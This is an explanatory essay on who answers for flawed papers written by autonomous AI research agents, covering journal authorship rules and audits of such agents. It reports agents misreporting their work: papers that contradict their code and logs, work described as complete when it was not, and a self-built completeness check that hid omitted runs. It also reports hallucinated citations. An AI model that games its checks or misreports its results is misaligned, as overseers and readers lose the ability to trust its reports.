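# Who is accountable when an autonomous AI agent produces a flawed scientific paper

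## What does it mean for an agent to produce a paper, and how do such papers go wrong?

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several stages of scientific research on its own and writes a paper. Most consist of one or more large language models (programs trained on text, which can also write code) with access to a literature database and a computer for running experiments. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and decides what happens to its output. If an operator sends a paper to a journal and it turns out to be wrong, somebody has to explain the mistake, correct the published record and perhaps pay for the damage. The software cannot do these things, and the people involved may have seen very little of the work.

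Programs have done pieces of research since the 1960s. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) starts the history with DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out molecular structures from chemical measurements, and then turns to Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran the experiments to test them. King also distinguishes an assistant, which helps with single tasks under close direction, from an "agentic scientific system", which plans and executes a whole computational workflow and may also write the report. Accountability problems arise mostly with agentic systems, because their operators can skip the intermediate steps entirely.

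### From question to submission

A paper goes through roughly six stages. Somebody picks a question, designs a study, gathers data, analyses them, writes the paper and submits it. Agents can now do most of the first five, at least where the data come from a computer or over the internet.

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, does research on machine learning, where the experiments are programs. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the system generates ideas and discards those too close to published work. It writes and runs the code, keeps notes on the results, then fills in a blank conference template section by section and looks up citations in an online index. FARS (Fully Automated Research System), from the company Analemma, does similar work in bulk. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report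 in *FARS* that one 417-hour run produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each.

Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, had agents run a psychology experiment on people. Their system, from the Brisbane company Explore Science, started from a visual memory task, a mental rotation task and a questionnaire on mental imagery. The agents chose a hypothesis, calculated how many participants they needed, wrote down their analysis plan in advance and drafted a listing on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. The study recruited 288 people, of whom 277 gave usable data. The agents then spent an average of eight and a half hours per study writing and debugging the analysis. They produced three manuscripts, two of which reused the first study's data. Each study took about 17 hours of processing and cost $114, on top of roughly $4,500 for the participants.

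| Stage | The AI Scientist (2025 workshop trial) | Explore Science's system | FARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Agent, from the workshop's theme; people kept the most promising ideas | Agent, within the tasks people supplied | Agent, from nine seed topics it was free to leave |
| Design | Agent | Agent, including sample size | Agent |
| Data | Agent ran the experiments as code | Agent drafted the online study; people obtained ethics approval and launched it | Agent ran the experiments as code |
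| Analysis | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Writing | Agent | Agent; people often picked between versions of figures | Agent |
| Submission | People chose three papers and sent them in | No journal submission; human experts assessed the manuscripts | People checked and labelled a small subset, then posted it to a preprint server |

In each case people supplied a starting point and decided where the paper went. Not all of the human steps were technically necessary. Wehr and colleagues note that the agent could have launched the experiment with one more command. They kept the launch manual so that somebody would check the settings before recruitment began. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google system that takes a problem from a human expert and produces a finished paper and working code without further help.

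Some researchers think the word "autonomous" overstates what these agents do. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that in the best-known successes in natural science, people still specified the problem, provided the dataset and defined success. They do not dispute autonomy in mathematics, where a proof checker can catch mistakes within seconds. Their point matters for accountability because an operator who chose the question and the data has clearly contributed to the work. But an operator can choose a dataset and still not know what the agent later did to it.

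### Papers that got through review

The AI Scientist's best-known result came in 2025, when Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The workshop had a fairly low bar, accepting 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. The team's own reviewers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People also filtered the system's outputs at each stage, but did not edit the papers.

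In October 2025 a group led from Stanford held Agents4Science, a conference that required an AI system to be the main author of each paper. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that it received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models reviewed each complete paper, a human expert read the 79 with the highest scores, and the committee accepted 48, all with an AI as first author. Human co-authors reported that the AI did at least 95 per cent of the work at every stage in 23.3 per cent of submissions and 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. People tended to be more involved in the hypothesis and design than in the analysis and writing.

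Agents4Science was an exception in allowing AI authors. Its organisers wrote in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) that almost all journals and conferences bar them, so elsewhere an agent's paper has to be submitted under a person's name, which is easy to arrange. 林 (2026) describes in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* a test in which Benjamin Skuse, a journalist for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, had FARS carry out a computational study in optics and write it up. Skuse deleted the notice that an automated system had done the research, put in his own name and sent the paper to the journal IEEE Access, whose editor knew of the test. The editor would have rejected it, chiefly because it relied so heavily on preprints, papers that no journal has yet reviewed.

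### An invented case, and the people in it

The following case is invented. A university researcher has an agent analyse hospital records to find out which dose of a drug works best. Forty values are missing from the records. The agent fills the gaps with plausible numbers, and the paper presents them as measurements. It also cites two studies that do not exist. The researcher reads only the abstract and submits the paper. A colleague signs as co-author without reading it. The journal publishes it, and a hospital that had no part in the study changes a dose because of the result.

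Filling gaps in data can be legitimate. Statisticians do it routinely and call it imputation, but they describe the method and allow for the extra uncertainty. Here a reader cannot tell that forty of the measurements are guesses.

Several parties are involved in this paper. The developer built the model or the agent system, and may be several parties. Wehr and colleagues, for example, combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Google in their own system. The researcher is the operator and, with the colleague, a named author. The researcher is also the corresponding author, who submits the paper and answers to the journal before and after publication. The university employs them both, a funder paid for the work, and the journal reviewed and published it. The hospital and its patients had no part in the project but are affected by the result.

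One person or team can hold several of these roles. For the optics paper, Skuse was both the operator and the sole named author, and Analemma was the developer. In the AI Scientist trial, the developers ran the system and submitted its papers themselves.

Asking who is "responsible" for the dosing paper combines three different questions. Accountability is the duty to explain and correct the work, and to bear consequences if it fails. Moral responsibility concerns blame, and depends on what a person knew, could have known and could have done. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to repay money. These can fall on different parties. The colleague put their name to the paper and so owes an explanation of it, yet may be less to blame than the researcher, who set the agent going. An institution may have to pay for a mistake that nobody in its management could have spotted. Guo, Di and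 colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect accountability to stay with human researchers as agents take over more of the work. Their view excludes the software but leaves open whether the researcher or the colleague is accountable.

### Honest error, unchecked error and invention

An honest error is a mistake made despite reasonable care, such as choosing a defensible statistical model that turns out to be the wrong one. An unchecked error is a mistake that went unnoticed because nobody compared the paper with the data, the code or the cited works. Invention means data or references that have no source. When an AI system generates a citation to a work that does not exist, the citation is called a hallucinated reference.

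Intent usually determines whether a human author's false number is an error or a fabrication. An agent's intent is obscure at best, so evaluators look in the record for a file that supports the number. Whether an error is honest or unchecked depends on how carefully a person looked for it. The evaluations of 2025 and 2026 give no clear rate for either kind because evaluators see the papers and not the operators, but they do show what an operator would have found by looking.

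Some of the flaws in such papers resemble ordinary scientific weaknesses. Human experts who read the three psychology manuscripts found a theory stretched beyond its subject, a claim of novelty that ignored earlier work, and an analysis that treated two perfectly correlated quantities as independent. The third study used only the 288 participants from the first, even though its required sample had been calculated as 566. Wehr and colleagues fairly note that human authors make many of the same mistakes, but one manuscript also gave different participant numbers in different sections, an error that one careful reading would catch.

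For FARS, Tang and colleagues recruited volunteer reviewers, who wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers in March and April 2026. The mean rating was 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 was the threshold for acceptance. Sixteen papers averaged 6, and fourteen of those had only one reviewer.

### How often the paper departs from the work

The largest recent test of whether agents report their own work faithfully is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026). Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and stated what a good follow-up would have to contain. Nine agents each wrote all 15 follow-ups, and an AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, compared each one with its code and logs.

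Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Ninety did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 described work as complete when the agent had not done it. A paper can appear in all three counts. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6 and Claude-Opus-5.5 on 4. No paper from the other six agents passed.

A single failed item was enough to put a paper among the 114 failures, though 104 would still have failed if the standard had been 90 per cent of the items. The judge was also the same model as the most successful agent. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 where the original judge had passed 6, but it ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models) in the same order. The exact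 failure rate therefore depends a good deal on the grader, but it seems much safer to say that most of these agents often misdescribe their own work.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found that most of the unsupported numbers were misplaced rather than fabricated. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand, and 53 were results that the files did not support. Of those, 47 were real values from the wrong place and 6 had no source in the files. After weighting for how they drew the sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were misplaced real values. One paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the matching 1.57 in the files was a timer reading in seconds. Another credited the proposed method with a score that belonged to the baseline it was meant to beat. The 6 numbers without a source may not have been invented either,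 since an agent can compute a value and fail to save it. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the findings of the original judge, which found results typed directly into the code and presented as computed in only 2 of the 135 papers.

By this report's definitions, most of these would be unchecked errors if an operator submitted them. The agents did check their own work, but badly. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found over-lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude-Fable-5 planned a set of experiments, left four out of its schedule, and then built a completeness check from that schedule, so the check missed the omission and reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

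### How often agents invent things

Rates of outright fabrication are harder to determine, partly because evaluators count it together with other faults. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, whose makers found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80 per cent of the cases they inspected. "Invalidated" is a broad category, and the agents in that test are now well over a year old. The FARS reviewers, who had access to code and logs, flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers, or 27.9 per cent. These problems ranged from hallucinated citations to methods that did not match the code. Flags were more common in reviews with low ratings, appearing in 43.5 per cent of those with a rating of 0 and 2 per cent of those with a rating of 6. The better papers may have had fewer problems, or reviewers may look less closely when a paper reads well.

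Hallucinated references are easier to count. An automated search of the 253 complete submissions to Agents4Science 2025 matched every reference in 111 of them, about 44 per cent. The other 142 had at least one reference that the search couldn't match. Bianchi and colleagues treat these unmatched references as potential hallucinations, so some may be real.

Whether an agent invents references depends largely on whether it looks papers up. When Wehr and colleagues switched off the part of their system that retrieves published papers, the output contained six hallucinated references on average; with it on, there were none. Skuse's test also suggests that retrieval matters. He made a first paper with the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, about a study that never took place, and 林 reports that a screening tool flagged 12 invented citations in it. The editor found none in the FARS paper. For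 ScientistTwo, Nam and colleagues report 0 hallucinated references out of 1,814, and say that every reported score came out the same when they ran the code again. They were auditing their own system, but the result suggests that a careful developer can eliminate this flaw. If so, the two nonexistent studies in the dosing paper would reflect a poor choice of tool as well as a failure to read.

The closest real setting to the forty filled-in values is a platform by Ifargan and colleagues that guides language models from a dataset to a finished paper. Xi (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) demonstrated the ability to generate accurate research manuscripts*, describes the platform as reliable on simpler tasks but says human intervention is still critical as the data grow more complex. Accurate material can also hide errors beside it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026)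 describes a working session in September 2026 in which the model Fable 5 presented correct tables from the result files together with three unsupported claims about how the study worked. The author noticed inconsistencies, distrusted the model's assurances and went back to the source documents.

Anyone with a search engine can discover that a cited study does not exist, and journals now have tools that check for this. Wrong numbers are harder to detect. In the IEEE Access test, the screening tools missed meaningless labels in the FARS paper's figures, which the editor spotted by eye. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that even when all of an agent's files are available, a simple search for the reported value accepts between 87 and 95 per cent of unsupported numbers, because the value usually occurs somewhere in the files. To find the forty guesses, somebody has to compare the agent's dataset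 with the original hospital records. The researcher has those records, but the journal and the hospital that changes the dose do not.

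## Can an AI system or its maker be the accountable author?

Almost no journal would list the agent as an author of the dosing paper. Thousands of medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors may not list or cite an AI system as an author, and humans remain responsible for the accuracy of anything it generates. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, has the same rule. In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes COPE's explanation that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the submitted work and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences.

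*The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2025) traces the ban on AI authorship to the winter of 2022–2023, when some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it made a substantial contribution, while Thorp opposed both AI authorship and any use of AI in preparing manuscripts. Most journals have taken a middle position, allowing researchers to use AI if they disclose it. Recent policies are more specific about human authors' duties. *AI and authorship*, a policy text from September 2026, makes human authors "solely accountable" for the content and requires them to verify the citations, data, code and statistical claims, nearly all of which a researcher who read only the abstract would have left unchecked.

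### The argument for the ban

COPE's main reason amounts to a short argument:

1. An author of a paper must be able to answer for it.
2. An AI system cannot answer for a paper.
3. Therefore an AI system cannot be an author.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny one of its premises. COPE's legal points give the claim about AI systems some further support, but they depend on current law, which a legislature could change. They also wouldn't exclude a company, which can own copyright and sign a licence like any other legal person. The argument therefore depends mainly on the idea of taking responsibility.

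Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that AI systems cannot answer for papers but denies that authors have to. He takes COPE to mean that answering for a paper requires being in a position to assert its conclusions and stand behind the methods that produced them. Many human authors can't do this. A data analyst may have little understanding of the hypothesis. In a trial spread over many hospitals, the people at one site may have expertise that nobody else in the group has, and no way to judge what happened at the other sites. Levy borrows the term "radically collaborative" for research in which not even the lead author grasps how all the parts work. Some fields also rely on models developed over so many years that nobody can now reconstruct the choices in them.

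If authors must answer for the whole paper, many people whom journals now list as authors do not qualify. Levy sees three options. Journals could drop the requirement and credit anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution, in which case he thinks some AI systems already qualify. They could enforce it and move most contributors into a lesser category, "authorship-lite", though many large studies would then have no author. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own part, which AI systems cannot do. People often cite Levy as a defender of AI authorship, but only the first of his three options allows it.

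Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied that answering for one's own part is what the rule means. Pär Segerdahl, a research ethicist at Uppsala, describes the exchange on The Ethics Blog. On Helgesson and Bülow's reading, every author must help with an investigation if somebody suspects a mistake or irregularity, both during the research and after publication. Authors have to vouch only for the part of the study that they have the insight and competence to judge. If they suspect trouble in another part, they must raise it and act to get it looked into, unless they can dismiss the suspicion at once.

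Levy had considered a similar reading and thought it not demanding enough, since a research coordinator with no part in the science could meet it by making sure that questions get investigated. That objection seems weak, because ICMJE also requires a substantial contribution to the work. Levy himself points out that an author has to meet all of ICMJE's conditions, so the coordinator would still not qualify. Helgesson and Bülow's reading is fairly close to how large human collaborations work, and it still excludes AI systems from authorship.

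This reading works much less well when an agent wrote the paper. In a human team, the local duties cover the whole paper because each part was done by someone who can answer for it. If an agent did the analysis, no listed author did. In the dosing case, the researcher chose the question and supplied the records, the colleague contributed nothing, and neither of them filled in the forty values. If authors answer only for what they have insight into, the researcher could reduce their responsibility by reading less. Helgesson and Bülow had human teams in mind and would presumably reject that result, but to avoid it their reading needs an extra clause saying that whoever uses an agent answers for the agent's part as if it were their own. ICMJE's principle that humans are responsible for AI-generated content has roughly this effect, although ICMJE doesn't specify which human.

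Segerdahl has a different worry, about Levy's first option. He doubts that an AI system makes intellectual contributions at all, since contributing involves judging criticism of one's own ideas and then defending or changing them. He was writing about ChatGPT, and agents now check and revise their own work, though often too leniently. The difference between agents and human researchers increasingly looks like one of degree, and the ban on AI authorship would be easier to defend if it didn't depend on agents being bad at research.

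### What an agent lacks

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend the ban while accepting that agents do research. They say an agent has causal agency, because it runs the analysis and produces the text, but they think it lacks moral agency. They compare it to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but nobody blames the child. People may well blame the parent, who helped to cause the accident by not watching, had a duty to watch, and can understand that duty.

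Resnik and colleagues hold that a moral agent must understand its obligations and have an internal motivation to act on them. They find too little evidence that current systems have the properties this requires, including consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history and emotions such as guilt or shame. They acknowledge that some philosophers require less and would grant today's systems a degree of moral agency. They also leave open that future systems might meet the stricter standard.

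This makes the ban depend, probably unnecessarily, on a disputed account of the mind. Whether or not agents are conscious, they are bad at explaining their work and at bearing consequences for it. They can generate explanations, but Lee and colleagues' audit gives little reason to rely on an agent's account of what it did. An agent also has no job or grant to lose, and a reader commenting on Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* observed that accountability can make no meaningful difference to software running on a server. The developer may have changed the model by the time anyone questions the paper, and Resnik and colleagues note that it isn't obvious when an updated system still counts as the same one.

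A paper with no eligible author is a harder problem for them. If the agent did nearly everything and the human made only a few suggestions, the agent can't answer for the paper and the human didn't contribute enough to qualify. Some of the papers at Agents4Science already came close to this. Resnik and colleagues reply that humans should contribute more, preferably from the beginning. If the work is already done, a person could still audit the data, reproduce an experiment or offer another interpretation. That is sensible advice for a researcher who means to follow the rules, but a less careful one can more easily add their name and say nothing, as Skuse did in his test of IEEE Access.

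Some critics would separate credit from accountability. Resnik and colleagues discuss a proposal, which they trace to Luciano Floridi among others, that journals should ask only who answers for a text, not who produced it. An AI system could then be listed as an author while humans remained accountable for everything. Resnik and colleagues reply that journals have never been able to detect ghostwriters reliably either, but still ban them. This reply addresses the difficulty of detection but not the proposal to split the two roles. The main problem with splitting them is that readers assume everyone listed as an author takes responsibility for the paper. If some do not, readers have to work out who does. Describing the agent's work in the methods section gives the same information without creating this problem.

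Having ruled out the agent, Resnik and colleagues place three duties on the scientists who use one:

- Oversee it throughout the project, treating it *as if* it were a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who will make mistakes and need criticism.
- Disclose what it did, prominently, with its name, model and version.
- Answer for the work after publication. This includes responding to questions, sharing data and code, correcting or retracting the paper where necessary, and facing any allegation of misconduct, even if it was the agent that fabricated the data.

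They anticipate the objection that so much supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and reply that efficiency should not come at the expense of rigour and accountability. They accept that some routine work, such as screening molecules, may later become highly automated. Even light supervision would have helped in the dosing case, because checking the reference list could have exposed the two nonexistent studies.

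Resnik and colleagues also concede that making scientists answer for an agent's fabrications may seem punitive, since research institutions don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's misdeeds. But they argue that, unlike a student, an agent can't take a share of the blame, so excusing the scientist would leave nobody responsible, which they find morally indefensible. This is a good argument that some human or organisation must answer for the paper, but a weaker one that it must be the scientist, because the developer also helped to cause the fault and can also answer for it.

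### A company on the author line

In May 2026 OpenAI released a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The only author was "OpenAI". When Fortnow's co-blogger mentioned the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. A commenter on Computational Complexity said that an AI system had also generated the prompt, so naming the prompt's writer might not have worked anyway. Another commenter noted that Anthropic had just announced its own disproof of the conjecture, with its model Claude as an author.

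These two practices differ considerably in accountability. ICMJE and COPE forbid listing Claude as an author, but OpenAI is a legal entity that can declare its interests, correct a paper and still answer for it after the employees involved have left. When OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science, it argued in a statement reproduced by Silicon Reckoner that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent where the proof came from. It added that its staff had prepared the manuscripts and wrote, "we take responsibility for their correctness".

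Many mathematicians object to this. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves authorship for humans. According to The Next Web, it advises individual mathematicians to disclose all use of AI, keep personal responsibility for the correctness of results, and refuse authorship to AI systems. One of its drafters told Silicon Reckoner's author that OpenAI's position, taking all of the responsibility and none of the credit, was "very clever and extremely political". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher in computer science, has stricter rules. Every author must be an identifiable human who takes full responsibility for all of the content. The ACM does not currently permit collective authorship, so OpenAI would have to name people to publish there.

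Silicon Reckoner also calls the Declaration's own position political, in the sense that it expresses a choice about how to organise research and doesn't follow from the concept of an author. That seems right, so the arrangements have to be compared by whether they produce someone who will answer for the paper. Fortnow suggests a middle course, in which OpenAI would list everyone who worked on the model and name at least a corresponding author. His precedent is the ATLAS Collaboration's paper on the Higgs boson, which was signed collectively but listed nearly three thousand members at the end. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, describe a February 2026 physics paper that took another approach. It listed four theorists and also Kevin Weil, an OpenAI employee, "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. This gives readers a person to write to, but he signed for the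 model's contribution and not for his own.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is a useful test case because outside experts found a flaw in it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI gave this and two other results to teams of outside "shepherds", who were to verify and explain the proofs, check which earlier work they drew on and decide how to release the material. In November the Yang–Mills team reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the proof passed their tests but did not properly credit the earlier work the construction rests on.

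The model can't answer for the missing credit, and the shepherds neither produced the proof nor took responsibility for it. When they released the rest of OpenAI's material, they marked it as unassessed and said that releasing it was not an endorsement. This leaves OpenAI, which can correct the manuscript and has a reputation to protect. But its promise about the ten results covered correctness, and a correct proof can still lack credit to the people whose work it builds on. A mathematician who felt slighted would ordinarily write to the corresponding author, who either knew the earlier papers or should have. If OpenAI is the only listed author, there may be no particular person who should have known them.

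Some questions about credit can only be answered by the company that made the AI system. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex while working with Levent Alpöge on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. After OpenAI produced its own result, he asked its employees whether the model had trained on his drafts. According to his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, they told him that the model had not looked up user data, but they did not answer when he asked again about training. He says he is not accusing anyone, and OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents had early sight of the work. Pennock, writing in American Scientist (2024), describes responsibility as being "ready and able to respond". OpenAI is able to answer the question about training, but by Buckmaster's account it was not ready to. Named authors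 aren't always ready to respond either, but colleagues and editors at least know whom to press.

Company authorship would cover few papers in any case. Fortnow argues that a model becomes a tool once its developer releases it, and that a researcher who uses it should disclose this but need not add the developer as an author. Most users seem to agree. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, with 6 per cent crediting it with a substantial contribution to the research. The same reasoning applies to the dosing paper. The AI's developer never saw the hospital records and couldn't say which forty values were missing, so a reader would learn very little from its signature. A company can plausibly answer as an author when it is also the operator,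 as OpenAI was for its own proofs. Whether a developer should pay for harm that its product causes is a separate question.

### What a proof checker can replace

OpenAI could promise correctness at little risk because software had checked its proofs. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof. A program then confirms that each step follows, so a reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. When Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, he posted four pages and a Lean archive. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, puts the archive at 17 million lines. No human is going to read all of that, but nobody needs to read it to know that the proof is valid, and for this one purpose the checker is better than an author's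 word.

A proof-checking program can't verify that the theorem in the file is the one announced, so it will accept a valid proof of a weaker statement. In early November Douglas and colleagues were therefore checking by hand that the definitions and problem statements in the Yang–Mills file matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. They later reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Somebody still has to vouch that the formal statement matches the claim in plain words, though this is a much smaller job than vouching for the whole proof.

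A checker doesn't provide an explanation either. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that starts where one of his papers left off. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he found the accompanying reasoning document "opaque", with a leap of intuition at the crucial point. He still wanted to know why anyone would have tried this approach and what else it might prove. He could have asked a human author. A company that presents a result as its system's achievement may have no employee who can explain it.

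Even so, a formal proof removes most of what could go badly wrong with a mathematics paper. Levy suggests that accountability may rest with the scientific community as a whole rather than with individual authors. This is now fairly realistic in mathematics, because anyone can download the file and run the checker, but most other fields have no equivalent. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematics, unlike most sciences, is not experimental. An empirical paper reports what happened to particular patients or instruments, and deduction alone cannot establish that those events took place.

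Pennock compares signing such a paper to endorsing a check at a bank. The scientist's signature certifies that they have verified the protocols, data, calculations and results, and will stand by them. Readers rely on the signature because they usually can't repeat the work themselves. Software could do some of the verification. Given the dosing paper's dataset, a program could confirm that the statistics were computed correctly and that the recommended dose follows from the numbers. But it would treat the forty guesses as measurements, because the agent recorded them that way.

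Research that consists entirely of computation falls in between. If a paper reports how well a program performed, another team can run the program again. A successful re-run establishes that the code produces the number, but not that the number means what the paper claims. The Yang–Mills committee faces the same problem, but it has precise definitions that make the problem manageable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found one paper in which an agent had credited its own method with the baseline's score. A re-run could have reproduced that score without revealing the mix-up.

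## What do the named authors owe, and what does the corresponding author add?

Journals bar the agent from the author line and its developer seldom signs, so the researcher and the colleague have to answer for the dosing paper. In medicine, most of the rules on what they owe go back to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, under which an author must meet four criteria:

1. Contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
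2. Draft the paper, or review it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Approve the version to be published.
4. Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Authors should also be able to say which co-author is responsible for which part, and should have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions.

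### Applying the criteria to an operator

Take an operator who does as little as possible. They type in a broad topic, start the run and submit whatever comes out.

This operator probably hasn't made a substantial contribution, because the agent chose the hypothesis, designed the study and did the analysis. That is arguable, since ICMJE doesn't define "substantial", but it does say that obtaining funding or generally supervising a research group is not enough on its own. Paying for the computing and checking that the run hasn't crashed seem very similar. The researcher in the dosing case has a stronger claim, because they chose the question and supplied the hospital records.

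Both fail the drafting and review criterion. The agent wrote the text, so they could only have met it by reviewing the paper critically, and reading an abstract does not count as critical review.

Approving a paper is easy, since submitting it presumably counts as approval, even if the researcher hasn't read it. Agreeing to be accountable for it is also easy, but honoring that agreement is much harder. To resolve a question about the forty values, the researcher would need the original records and the agent's dataset, code and logs. If they kept only the finished manuscript, they could do very little to resolve it. They also couldn't truthfully tell an editor which co-author was responsible for the analysis, because none of them was.

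The colleague neither contributed to the paper nor reviewed it. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (Kiermer, Adams and colleagues, 2026) calls this honorific authorship and objects that it gives credit to someone who can't account for the research. The colleague may not have connected credit with accountability. In September 2024 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found authorship guidelines on the websites of 145 leading US research universities, but only 61 explicitly linked the two.

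Taken literally, then, the criteria would leave the dosing paper without an author and move the researcher and the colleague to the acknowledgments. At some publishers, nobody could then submit the paper either. BioMed Central's *Editorial Policies*, for example, require an author, not a third party, to submit each manuscript.

In practice, the authorship criteria don't stop the paper, because ICMJE has the authors decide who qualifies and tells editors not to. The criteria are therefore applied by the people who would fail them. ICMJE also holds humans responsible for AI-generated material, so the researcher has an author's duties despite not qualifying as one.

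The researcher could fairly easily have qualified as an author. ICMJE says anyone who contributes substantially should have the opportunity to review and approve the manuscript, so a critical reading before submission would have been enough. The minimal operator would have had to do more, such as taking a real part in interpreting the results.

Some publishers ask for less. PLOS's *Authorship* policy, which here applies to all its journals except PLOS Medicine, requires only one kind of substantial contribution, along with approval and accountability. The researcher would probably qualify there without having read the paper. Cambridge University Press' *Authorship and contributorship for journals* reproduces ICMJE's list but joins the first three items with "and/or". Read literally, this lets even the minimal operator qualify by approving the paper and agreeing to be accountable. Cambridge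 presumably doesn't intend this, since it also expects authors to meet their discipline's norms for authorship. Looser criteria ensure that someone can sign an agent's paper, but that person may know nothing about its contents.

### Is running an agent like running a laboratory?

Senior scientists often sign papers without having written any of the text. In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue that people who direct a language model can be authors in the same way. They describe two professors, Smith and Jones. Smith gives her postdoc the idea for a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. The postdoc writes a draft and revises it after Smith criticises it. Smith then checks the argument and the references, and signs as senior author. Jones does the same with a language model and discloses that she used it. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that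 Jones must count as an author, because Smith does and Jones contributed exactly what Smith did.

Smith clearly meets ICMJE's criteria, so a critic who denies that Jones is an author has to find a relevant difference between their contributions. The critic could point out that Smith trains a junior colleague and Jones doesn't. Hurshman and colleagues reply that this may be a good reason to discourage Jones's way of working, but it doesn't make her any less of an author. The critic could also argue that someone must mean what a text says, and a language model has no intention to communicate. Hurshman and colleagues reply that Jones supplies the intention when she reviews the output and endorses it as what she wants to say.

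Both replies seem right, and the argument succeeds for someone who works as Jones does, but the researcher in the dosing case didn't work that way. Hurshman and colleagues say that it is dishonest to claim authorship without vetting the model's output, and that some irresponsible users are not authors at all. An operator also can't claim authorship by comparing running an agent to running a laboratory, because under ICMJE's criteria general supervision of a laboratory doesn't make someone an author.

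The analogy is weaker when it comes to trust. Hurshman and colleagues admit that Jones has to check more than Smith, because Smith can hope that a human postdoc won't make stupid mistakes. They also suggest that when a paper has one human author and a language model, the human may have to vouch for every part of it. They note that this oddly makes a responsible Jones in some sense *more* of an author than Smith.

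The difference gets larger when an agent also handles the data. Smith and Jones are both writing for a bioethics journal, where a careful reader can assess most of what matters because the argument and references are on the page. In the dosing paper, the important evidence is in a separate dataset, so the head of a laboratory could read a postdoc's draft very critically and still miss forty invented measurements. But the postdoc would know about them, would have to lie if asked, and would be risking their career. An operator can question the agent too, but Lee and colleagues' audit suggests that its account of its own work may well be wrong. Reading the manuscript critically would therefore satisfy ICMJE's criterion on review but could still leave the forty invented values in place.

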